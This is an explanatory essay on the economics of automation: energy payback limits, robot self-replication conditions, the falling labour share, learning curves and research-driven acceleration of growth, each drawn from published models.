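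In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy has the longest payback time of any industry. The calculation again leaves out buildings and services that only human workers need, and gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year for the whole economy. If solar power replaces fossil fuels, the payback time for electricity rises from one month to 19 months, and the maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year. Free energy would raise the maximum only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

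Binder then asks how short the energy payback time for solar power could become after decades of engineering. The proposed panel is a thin plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground. It lasts one year instead of 25, which saves most of the material in an ordinary panel. With iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. If the factories that make it and the time they take to build are included, the energy supply could double every 16 days.

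The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Even if the payback time were several times longer, energy would no longer be the tightest limit. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would become the tightest limit instead, but thinks vehicles, robots and chips might, because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. These limits are also much harder to estimate from basic physics, so the growth rate of a whole economy with advanced technology remains unknown.

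Materials and land limit how long such growth could last. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. At around 100 terawatts, the proposed solar cells would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine, so engineers would need other designs or new sources, such as iodine from seawater. Covering all land with panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, 330 times present use. If energy use doubled every year along with output, the economy would run out of land for panels in less than nine years.

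## What happens when robots help make robots and people still work

Binder's fully automated economy has no workers and so no wages. Ray and Mookherjee (2020), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, model an economy in which people keep working and robots compete with them for jobs. They conclude that income can grow without limit while labour's share, the part of national income that people earn by working, shrinks towards zero. This result depends on a condition that concerns only the robot-making industry.

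### When robots can replace the people who make them

The model has many consumer goods and three products that help make other things: machines, robot services and education. Machines complement labour, and robots replace it. People can buy education to move to another occupation, but the number of people is fixed.

Ray and Mookherjee illustrate the condition with a robot industry whose yearly output is

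*y* = 2*kl* / (*k* + *l*)

Here *k* is machine-years, *l* is years of labour and *y* is robot-years. A robot-year is the work of one robot for a year. One machine-year and one year of labour make one robot-year. Adding machines helps less and less because the elasticity of substitution is only 0.5. However many machines are added, a robot-year takes more than half a year of labour.

If one robot does the work of two people, then with enough machines, about a quarter of a robot-year can replace the half-year of labour, leaving the industry three quarters of its output to sell. If a robot does only 0.4 of a person's work, replacing that labour takes 1.25 robot-years. The industry would use more robot work than it produces, so it still needs people.

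The self-replication condition is that the robot industry, given as many machines as it wants, can make a robot-year with less than one robot-year of work. In symbols,

lim *c*(η, 1/ν) < 1 as η → 0

The function *c* gives the lowest cost of making a robot-year, measured in robot-years. A machine-year costs η, which falls towards zero as machines become plentiful. One robot can do the work of ν people, so a year of labour costs 1/ν robot-years. In the example, *c* approaches 1/(2ν) as η approaches zero, and the condition holds if ν is above 0.5. With a Cobb-Douglas function such as *y* = √(*kl*), the condition holds however small ν is, because enough machines can make up for almost any shortage of labour.

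In an earlier version of the paper, Mookherjee and Ray (2020) called this a "singularity condition", but it does not make growth accelerate.

### Why the condition matters outside the robot industry

Let a machine-year cost 1, and suppose again that a robot does the work of two people. The effect then spreads in five steps:

1. Robot makers can replace a year of labour with half a robot-year, so they never pay more for it than half the price of a robot-year.
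2. This puts a ceiling on the price of robots. If robots do all the work in the industry, a robot-year costs 2, because it takes one machine-year and half a robot-year.
3. Other industries can buy robot work at that price. If a robot does the work of two people there as well, replacing a year of labour costs them at most 1.
4. As people save, machines become more plentiful relative to workers, and wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Once a year of human labour costs more than 1, automation pays.
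5. Robots can then supply whatever further labour a growing industry needs, at a price that does not rise.

The table shows what it costs to replace a year of human labour as wages rise, with everything measured in machine-years.

| Yearly wage | Cost of replacement if a robot does the work of 2 people | Cost of replacement if a robot does 0.4 of a person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
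| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 151 |

If the robots are weaker, people have to make them, so their price rises with wages. Replacing a worker always costs more than employing one, so no industry automates.

If the condition holds, income can keep growing even if technology never improves. Suppose building a machine takes one year of machine time and one year of labour, which together cost at most 2, and the finished machine rents for 1 a year. If a tenth of it wears out each year, it returns at least 40 percent a year, however many machines there already are. Even if only some households are patient enough to save at that return, they will keep adding to their wealth, and the economy will approach AK growth.

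### Rising wages and a vanishing share

In the example, wages stop rising once they reach the cost of robots. A fixed number of people then earn a fixed total while output keeps growing, so labour's share tends to zero.

Wages can keep rising in the full model because it has an endless range of goods, including some that people make far better than robots do. Suppose a year of robot work costs 2. If a robot matches one person at welding, a welder's yearly wage can rise to 2 before a robot is cheaper. The wage can rise to 20 in a job where a robot does a tenth of a person's work, and to 200 in a job where it does a hundredth. Workers who lose one job to robots can retrain for another in which people have a bigger advantage. If retraining costs stay within some limit, every worker's wage eventually grows without bound. Otherwise, some people may remain stuck in occupations where wages have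 stopped rising.

Labour's share still tends to zero because the jobs that remain for people account for a shrinking share of what consumers buy. Ray and Mookherjee assume that, at high incomes, how people divide their spending among goods depends on prices and no longer on income. Spending on each good then grows roughly in line with income. Each industry has to expand to meet it, and can do so only by adding robots because the number of people is fixed.

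The labour share can fall steeply even if wages rise steadily. If output grows by 4 percent a year and total wages by 1 percent, workers earn 2.7 times as much after a century, but the labour share falls from 60 percent to about 3 percent.

Education cannot close this gap because people cannot multiply their labour as they can their capital. Mookherjee and Ray give the example of a bank manager, who cannot become two or three bank managers, whereas the owner of one machine can save up for more. In some older growth models, people can add to their skills without limit and labour keeps a steady share of income. Mookherjee and Ray instead assume that each further improvement within an occupation eventually becomes extremely expensive, which seems realistic for a human lifetime.

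A vanishing labour share doesn't have to make anyone poor, since workers can also own capital. But it would leave a person who owns no capital further and further behind the average, which is the problem Albus's citizen's dividend was meant to solve.

### Four ways labour could keep its share

Ray and Mookherjee list four reasons labour's share of income might not fall towards zero. The most direct is that the robot industry fails the self-replication condition. Robots then become more expensive as wages rise, which holds back automation in other industries. If labour and machines are also complements in every industry, labour's share stays above some positive minimum. Fanuc's factories do not establish that the condition holds, because they still need people and outside suppliers. Ray and Mookherjee's example of self-replication comes from a 2017 newspaper report about Google software that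 builds other AI software, but writing software is only a small part of making a robot.

People may also remain indispensable for some goods, such as live music or hand-made pottery. As wages rise, so do the prices of these goods, and labour's long-run share cannot exceed the share of spending that goes to them. That share of spending depends on how buyers respond to the higher prices. If the price of a concert doubles and ticket sales fall by 40 percent, spending on concerts rises by 20 percent, but if sales fall by 60 percent, spending falls by 20 percent. When buyers respond as strongly as in the second case, labour's share still tends to zero.

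Demand could shift towards human-made goods as people get richer. Ray and Mookherjee accept that this would protect labour, but they see no reason why demand should keep moving in that direction. In *Discussion*, a commentary on a more recent model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite ample evidence that richer consumers shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment, which employ many people today. The shift would help labour in the long run only if robots stay bad at the work.

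The remaining possibility is technical progress that favours labour, such as the creation of new tasks that only people can do. Ray and Mookherjee ask why robots could not do new tasks just as well. In their extension of the model, inventors earn more by improving the input that firms spend more on. As capital accumulates, spending on it grows, so capital improves at least as fast as labour. Goods become so cheap that real wages rise without limit, but labour's share of income still disappears.

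### Has cheaper capital already lowered labour's share?

Ray and Mookherjee draw their evidence from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013), which uses data on 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. Labour's share of corporate income trended down in 42 of them, and the global share fell by about 5 percentage points. Over the same period, investment goods became about 25 percent cheaper relative to consumer goods. Labour's share fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster, and Karabarbounis and Neiman used this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25. At that value, cheaper investment goods explain roughly half of the global decline in labour's share.

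The effect of cheaper capital on labour's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital starts with 35 percent of income and becomes 25 percent cheaper to use. At an elasticity of 1.25, firms buy so much more capital that its share rises to 37.6 percent, and labour's share falls by 2.6 percentage points. At an elasticity of 0.8, capital's share falls to about 33 percent, and labour's share rises. Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge that most other estimates are below 1. They argue that theirs is better suited to long-run changes because it is based on differences in trends across countries, while most others are based on changes over time within a single country.

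Ray and Mookherjee's account is consistent with both findings. Machines and labour may be complements within each industry, while robots gradually replace the people who supply the labour. The economy as a whole then behaves as if the elasticity were above 1.

An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) objects that if firms were buying more capital to replace workers, investment should have risen as a share of the economy, and it has not. This is a fair point, but the rise would be small, and other changes could easily mask it. For example, at an elasticity of 1.25, a 25 percent fall in price would raise investment from 20 percent of output to 21.5 percent.

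A second article from the World Economic Forum (2016) describes research that attributes the whole decline in labour's share in the US to intellectual property, such as software and the results of research. Intellectual property grew from 8 percent of US investment in 1947 to 26 percent in 2013. Counting it as investment doubles the fall in labour's share and moves its start back to 1947, long before the period that Karabarbounis and Neiman study. This fits the idea that software replaces people, but it weakens the case that cheaper equipment caused the decline.

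*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) mentions two rival explanations for the decline in labor's share of income: Rognlie attributes it to rising property values and rents, and Barkai to higher profit margins. Karabarbounis and Neiman also find that margins rose, but accounting for this barely changes their estimate of the effect of cheaper capital.

The labour share has continued to fall. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, estimates a worldwide decline of roughly 6 percentage points since 1980 and still considers technology the most plausible cause, while acknowledging that this is not necessarily the dominant view among economists. At that pace, a labour share of 60 percent would take about four centuries to reach zero.

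None of this evidence tests the self-replication condition. Investment goods became cheaper mainly because of progress in computing, and people still did much of the work of making them. The data could show that cheaper capital replaces labour, but not that robots can replace the people who make them.

### When saving comes out of wages

Benzell and colleagues reach a much gloomier result than Ray and Mookherjee. In their model, people live for two periods, working and saving when young and spending everything when old. Some workers provide services, while others write software, which combines with capital to make goods. At first, software lasts one period. Then a breakthrough allows 70 percent of it to remain useful in the next.

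Programmers do well at first because their work now has lasting value. As old software accumulates, demand for new software falls, and so do wages. The young then save less, and they spend part of their savings on old software instead of new capital. With less capital, wages fall further. The table shows the results when the young save 20 percent of their income and when they save 95 percent.

| Change from the starting level | Early peak, 20% saved | Long run, 20% saved | Early peak, 95% saved | Long run, 95% saved |
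|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | +16% | −13% | +41% | +18% |
| Wages | +11% | −32% | +47% | −1% |
| Capital stock | no rise | −65% | +14% | −35% |

In the low-saving case, labour's share drops from 76 to 58 percent, and later generations are 17 percent worse off than people were before the breakthrough. Everyone in the model still has a job, but the young earn too little to buy enough capital for the next period. Benzell and colleagues describe this shortage of saving as machines undermining their own customer base, which makes it sound like a lack of consumer demand.

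The two models differ mainly in who saves. Ray and Mookherjee's households live forever, or care about their descendants as much as themselves, and they reinvest income from capital. In Benzell and colleagues' model, the old receive that income and consume it. If wages have a ceiling and all saving comes out of wages, the capital stock has a ceiling too. Growth would also stop in Ray and Mookherjee's simple example if all saving came out of wages, even with robots that can make robots.

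Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on generations being selfish. They cite evidence that families share resources across generations less fully than a model with altruistic generations requires. However, growth in Ray and Mookherjee's model needs only one sufficiently patient group, and firms and governments can save too. Benzell and colleagues propose that governments tax the workers who gain from the breakthrough and save the proceeds. Together, the models probably show that somebody has to reinvest the income from capital when production is automated, rather than that robots will make everyone poorer.

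Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, use a related model and also find that better robots are more likely to hurt the young and future generations when saving is low. In some cases, small improvements do lasting harm while large ones help. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, also find that small improvements can do harm, but by affecting people's careers instead of their saving. If firms automate junior jobs, fewer people enter careers that depend on experience, and the supply of experienced workers shrinks. This can lower long-run output when automation saves little money.

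### When computing power sets the limit

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless it gets more of that work or the work becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and food. The rest, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is "supplementary", and the economy can grow without more of it.

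As compute grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Since *H* is fixed, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, and labour's share, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), tends to zero.

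Wages do not fall to zero, because a worker saves compute that firms can use elsewhere. If replacing a nurse takes compute worth $30,000 a year, a nurse can earn up to $30,000. More compute does not lower that limit, since each additional unit still produces *A*. The same limit applies to supplementary work, which people keep only because they already do it for less than the compute would cost.

This ceiling is the main difference from Ray and Mookherjee's result on wages. Restrepo assumes a limited list of tasks, each of which AI can do with a finite amount of compute. Ray and Mookherjee allow an endless series of occupations in which people's advantage over robots keeps increasing, so people can always move to a better-paid job. It is hard to see why such a series should exist in reality, but people have often found new kinds of work.

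Restrepo's rough figures suggest that labour's share could take a while to collapse. A human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and all the world's computers perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. To match eight billion brains, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. The share could fall sooner if AI needs much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

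Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI, because otherwise workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or minerals that the AI economy has made more expensive. Thompson and colleagues add that this compares wages with those in an economy with no automation at all, so workers could still be worse off than they are today. In Restrepo's model, if compute is plentiful and the pace of automation depends on progress in software, people with a scarce skill earn a premium until AI can do the last of their tasks, and then their wages drop suddenly.

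Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, so lower wages cannot reduce investment as they do in Benzell and colleagues' model. Thompson and colleagues consider this a serious omission. They report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent between 2008 and 2013, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. If efficiency stops improving, more compute requires proportionally more spending, and somebody has to save the money. The owners of compute could save it out of their growing income. If the money had to come from wages, which have a ceiling in Restrepo's model, compute would eventually stop growing, and so would output.

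## When falling costs make growth speed up

A fully automated economy grows at a constant rate if building a machine always takes the same amount of machine work. If that amount falls as producers gain experience, the same work builds more machines, and the larger stock lets producers gain experience faster. Each doubling of the stock then takes less time than the last, so growth accelerates.

### The arithmetic of acceleration

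The learning curve, also called Wright's law, is the usual way to describe gains from experience. On this curve, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. If *K* is the number of machines produced so far, the cost of the next one is proportional to *K*<sup>−*b*</sup>. If cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, *b* is about 0.32, because 2<sup>−0.32</sup> is about 0.8.

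Suppose that machines never wear out, so that the stock equals cumulative production, and that all output goes into new machines. The number of new machines a year is output divided by cost. Output is proportional to *K*, so

growth rate = *g*₀ × (*K*/*K*₀)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *g*₀ and *K*₀ are the starting growth rate and the starting stock. At a *b* of 0.32, each doubling of the stock raises the growth rate by 25 percent, so the next doubling takes only 0.8 times as long. The table starts from a growth rate of 0.69 a year, at which the stock would double every year if costs stayed the same.

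| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Stock, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 months | 0.9 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 9 months | 1.6 years | 4 times |
| 5th | 4 months | 3.0 years | 32 times |
| 10th | 6 weeks | 4.0 years | 1,000 times |
| 20th | 5 days | 4.4 years | 1 million times |

The doubling times never add up to more than about 4.5 years, however many doublings there are, so the formula gives an infinite stock at that point. In general this happens after 1/(*b* × *g*₀) years, and any *b* above zero makes growth accelerate. No economy can produce infinitely many machines, so at least one assumption has to fail before the 4.5 years are over.

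A cost floor would end the acceleration. If materials and energy keep a machine from costing less than a fifth of its original price, the growth rate levels off at five times its starting value after about seven doublings, and the stock then doubles every ten weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar path for AI that improves itself, in which progress speeds up only while each round of improvement takes less time than the last, and then settles into fast exponential growth.

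Build times also slow growth. If new machines take half a year to come into use, the starting growth rate drops from 0.69 to 0.53. A tenfold fall in machine costs then raises it to only 2.2, and a second tenfold fall raises it to 5.2. Growth still accelerates, but the stock of machines never becomes infinite, because machines bought with today's output don't start work for half a year.

The cost in the formula is the machine work needed to build a new machine, while learning curves measure cost in money or hours of labour. If a robot becomes cheaper because its maker employs fewer people, that saving doesn't help an economy in which robots already do all the work. The saving also has to extend to all kinds of capital. If robots make up a tenth of the capital that has to multiply, the growth rate would rise by only 11 percent even if robots took no machine work to build.

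### Does production lower costs, or does time?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested learning curves on 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did almost as well.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r* and cost falls at a steady rate μ, the data will fit a learning curve with *b* = μ/*r*, whatever made the cost fall. The table uses estimates for 51 technologies from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). The last column shows when the acceleration formula would give an infinite stock if growth started at a rate of 0.69 and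 all machines followed the same curve.

| Technology | Growth of cumulative production, % a year | Fall in cost, % a year | Fall in cost per doubling, % | Years to an infinite stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 43 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Primary aluminium | 10 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Solar panels | 37 | 11 | 23 | 4 |
| Transistors | 79 | 39 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 2 | 4 | 69 | 0.9 |

Isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, appears to have the steepest curve in the table, but the data cover only nine years, in which cumulative production rose by about a fifth. The calculation attributes the whole fall in cost to that small increase and then extrapolates to a doubling that never took place.

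Causation can also run the other way, since products usually sell more when they become cheaper. To separate the two effects, researchers need a case in which production changed for reasons other than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American production in the Second World War, when demand depended mainly on the fighting. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Yet labour hours per car kept falling, roughly in line with cumulative production.

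They estimated the fall in cost per doubling in three datasets, first crediting everything to experience and then allowing for steady improvement over time:

| Wartime data | Fall per doubling, experience only | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of more than 500 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
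| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience thus seems to lower costs, but by less than a simple learning curve implies. The estimate for contract prices is imprecise. Labour per unit may also have fallen partly because plants installed more machinery, which would not reduce the machine work needed to build a machine.

If only half of the 20 percent curve reflects experience, *b* is 0.16, each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, and the formula gives an infinite stock after nine years. Cost declines that happen over time regardless of production would still help at first, but they matter less as doublings get shorter. At 5 percent a year, costs fall by only 0.4 percent during a four-week doubling.

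The two laws may soon become easier to tell apart. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 if their capacity kept growing at the current rate, so growth has to slow before then. If costs depend on production, they should then fall more slowly too. A boom in robot production would also test this, since robot costs should fall faster if they depend on production.

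### Why a learning rate may not last

In about three quarters of the 51 learning-curve series, cumulative production doubled fewer than five times. Only five series cover more than ten doublings: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and solar panels. These are mostly electronic products, which benefited from miniaturisation.

A learning rate can also fall because some parts of a product become cheaper and others don't. Suppose a wind farm costs 100, half for turbines and half for installation, and only turbines become cheaper, by 20 percent per doubling. The first doubling lowers the total cost by 10 percent. After ten doublings the turbines cost about 5, and the next doubling lowers the total cost by about 2 percent.

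Baumgärtner and Farmer found something similar. Wind turbines became about 4 percent cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall, probably because larger turbines are harder to install. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. In solar power, the panels and the rest of the system both became 12 percent cheaper a year. If that continues, solar power would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, or $12 to $15 if costs depend on production and production slows.

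Learning rates can rise as well. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, studied more than 4,400 rocket launches and found that the cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell by 21 percent each time the total weight launched doubled. The rate was 17 percent during the Cold War and 44 percent afterwards. Within a single family of rockets, it was only about 6 percent. Much of the overall decline came from moving cargo to cheaper kinds of rocket.

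For robots that build copies of themselves, the 6 percent figure is probably more appropriate. It corresponds to a *b* of 0.09, with which the formula gives an infinite stock after 16 years. Faster acceleration would require new designs, which take research as well as production.

Some costs rise with experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that the cost of nuclear reactors has increased worldwide, although South Korea lowered its own. They expect mass-produced equipment to benefit from experience gained anywhere in the world, while savings in construction depend more on local workers, firms and rules. Robots are mass-produced, but the factories, mines and power lines that have to multiply with them are mostly built on site.

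### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar applied learning curves to an automated economy in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect growth to pass through three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do.

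In the first stage they estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They get there by multiplying three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive with AI guidance, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms already are.
- The number of manual workers doubles as office workers lose their jobs to AI.

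This is a one-time gain, and the estimate is probably too high. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment or products, which advice from AI would not provide. More and better workers also need machines to work with. If production is Cobb-Douglas and capital receives 40 percent of income, making the workforce four times as effective multiplies output by only 2.3. The three gains together then raise output about sevenfold instead of twelvefold.

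Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time for the second stage in two ways. The first compares American manufacturing's output with its capital. In 2022 the sector added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it has. If new capital started producing as soon as it was ready, the doubling time would fall to 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock also wore out each year, it would be 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar then reduce the two-year estimate to one year or less, because factories could run at night and AI could manage them two to four times as productively. Binder also estimates about a year, using much more detailed data.

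The second method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a $100,000 purchase price in five months. The estimate is then raised to one to two years, because rapid growth would require new factories as well as robots, and then halved, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

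This method is weaker, as they acknowledge. The $240,000 is what a robot could earn while human wages still set the price of its work. Once millions of robots compete for the same jobs, that price would fall, even though they could build new robots just as quickly as before.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the acceleration by comparing how many times production has to double before cost halves in different areas. They give 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy, 3 for the economy as a whole and 0.2 for Moore's law. From these figures they conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The 20 percent curve, with about three doublings, is in the middle of that range.

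The figures for the whole economy and Moore's law are not learning curves, because they come from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues that measured research effort rather than production. In the production data, the cost of transistors halved after about 1.2 doublings, not 0.2.

The evidence on robots is weaker still. It consists of a claim by the investment firm ARK Invest that robot costs halve with every doubling, and Davidson and Hadshar note that the firm did not publish its raw data. *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* used this rate to forecast a price below $11,000 per robot by 2025, which proved too low. Fanuc's history suggests a slower decline. Its monthly output doubled about seven times between 1981 and 2021. If robot work became ten times cheaper over roughly the same period, as guessed earlier, its cost fell by about 27 percent per doubling,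 and part of that fall came from progress in electronics.

Even a good estimate of this rate would describe robots built by people, not by other robots. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) model humanoid robots that become better at making robots as their number grows. They say that no production data yet show how strong this effect is. In their model, robots can increase their own numbers only if they build new ones faster than old ones retire. If each robot builds 0.05 robots a year and a tenth of the stock retires each year, people have to build the rest to keep the stock from shrinking until the robots become at least twice as productive.

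### How fast could doublings become?

Davidson and Hadshar suggest, partly by comparison with animals, that robots might eventually double in number within days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains and can behave in complex ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same comparison and adds that engineers can plan ahead, while evolution cannot work through changes that are harmful at first to reach something useful later. But flies and rats grow on food that other organisms have already turned into sugars and proteins. Machines would have to start from ore and rock, or rely on other machines that do, and those machines would have to double just as fast.

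Their other basis is an extrapolation of learning curves. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth and needed 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, or about 12,000 per person. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots built so far. If every thousandfold increase in production made growth ten times faster, a doubling time of one year would shrink to about nine hours. More cautious assumptions give several days, and the most optimistic give less than a second.

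A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, more than almost any technology has on record. The result of less than a second also shows that the method doesn't account for physical limits. A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* points to one such limit, the energy payback time of solar panels. Even with the plastic panels proposed in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the energy supply would take 16 days to double. Doubling times of weeks seem physically possible, but only with technology that nobody has built yet.

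### When computers get cheaper at an outside rate

Much earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson had shown that growth can reach a far higher rate without continuing to accelerate. In his model, computer prices halve every two years, regardless of how many computers people buy. At first computers only complement workers, but eventually they become cheap enough to replace them.

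Economic growth in the model follows the formula

growth rate = (*a* + α*n* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

Here *a* is general technical progress, *n* is population growth and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, γ and β measure how strongly output responds to labour, computers and other capital, respectively. Hanson sets *a* at 1 percent a year, *n* at 1.5 percent and *p* at about 35 percent, the continuous rate at which prices halve in two years.

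| | Weight of labour (α) | Weight of other capital (β) | Weight of computers (γ) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines replace workers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4.3% a year | 16 years |
| After machines replace workers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 45% a year | 18 months |

When machines take over, labour's weight moves to computers. The falling price of computers then matters more than 13 times as much as before. Reinvestment also amplifies the effect of cheaper computers more strongly, because the denominator shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23. But the new growth rate is constant, because faster growth doesn't make computer prices fall any faster.

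Almost all of the increase depends on that outside fall in computer prices. If computers stopped getting cheaper once they had replaced workers, growth would be 1 percent divided by 0.23, or 4.3 percent a year, the same as before. That is much slower than AK growth because the weights add up to only 0.77, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. Hanson chose these values to be conservative. Raising all the weights by a fifth, while keeping the initial growth rate about the same, cuts the later doubling time to less than six months.

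Hanson also tries a version in which technology and computer prices follow learning curves, with exponents of 0.23 and 0.89. These values reproduce the original 16-year doubling time and fall in computer prices. But if just 4 percent of labour is replaced, lowering labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the economy accelerates.

The threshold is this low only if all progress comes from production. If experience mattered half as much (exponents of 0.115 and 0.445) and the rest of progress came with time, growth would stay steady until machines had replaced about 77 percent of labour, and would still accelerate after that.

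## When AI also does the research

Experience makes a familiar machine cheaper to build, but new kinds of machines mostly come from research. If AI takes over research, a growing stock of machines and computers also produces new designs, and better designs make the stock grow faster. Growth accelerates if this loop is strong enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Ideas differ from machines because any number of factories can use the same idea. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu contrast the chain rule of calculus, which everyone can use at once, with a building, which has less room per person as more people move in. A design that cuts the work of building a machine by 1 percent frees 10 machines in an economy where 1,000 machines build other machines, and 10,000 in an economy where a million do.

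An economy that doubles its workers and factories can double its output with existing designs. If it also doubles its research, output more than doubles. Besiroglu argues that growth has stayed modest because the human population can grow by only a few percent a year, a limit that does not apply to AI researchers. Clancy replies that electricity and computers also transformed work, yet American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year.

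### How research produces technology

Economists describe research with an "idea production function". In its usual form,

growth rate of technology = *c* × *A*<sup>φ−1</sup> × *S*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and maintaining the same growth rate takes more and more research.

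The evidence clearly supports the second case. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured American research effort as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the pay of college graduates. This effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth fell somewhat. Growth per unit of research effort fell 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. Dividing that rate by productivity growth of about 1.5 percent a year gives an estimate of 1 − φ, which was 3.4 in the 2017 version and 3.1 in the version published in 2020. At 3.1, an economy that has doubled its technology needs almost nine times as much research to keep improving at the same rate.

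Returns to research are the percentage rise in technology from a 1 percent rise in cumulative research effort, and they equal λ/(1 − φ) in the formula. With λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 3.1, they are 0.32, so doubling cumulative research effort would raise technology by about 25 percent.

Suppose AI permanently raises research effort tenfold and that effort would otherwise have stayed constant. Technology would at first improve by 15 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. But faster progress would also make new ideas harder to find sooner, and after about 19 years growth would fall back to 1.5 percent, with technology roughly twice as advanced as at the start. The same progress would have taken almost two centuries at the old level of effort. The gain is very large, but it happens only once unless research effort keeps growing.

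### The condition for accelerating growth

Research effort does keep growing if capital does the research, because a richer economy can build more computers and laboratories. Suppose a constant share of capital goes to research and a constant share of output to new capital. Leaving out wear, the two stocks then grow as follows:

growth rate of technology ∝ *A*<sup>φ−1</sup> × *K*<sup>λ</sup>

growth rate of capital ∝ *A*<sup>σ</sup> × *K*<sup>α−1</sup>

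The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent σ measures how strongly output responds to technology, and α measures how strongly it responds to capital. With α below 1, capital has diminishing returns, since the number of workers is fixed.

Each stock needs the other to grow in order to keep up its own pace. If technology improves by 1 percent, capital can grow by σ/(1 − α) percent without slowing down. For each 1 percent improvement in technology, research needs (1 − φ)/λ percent more capital to keep its own growth rate from falling. Growth accelerates if the first figure is larger than the second, which means

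λσ > (1 − φ)(1 − α)

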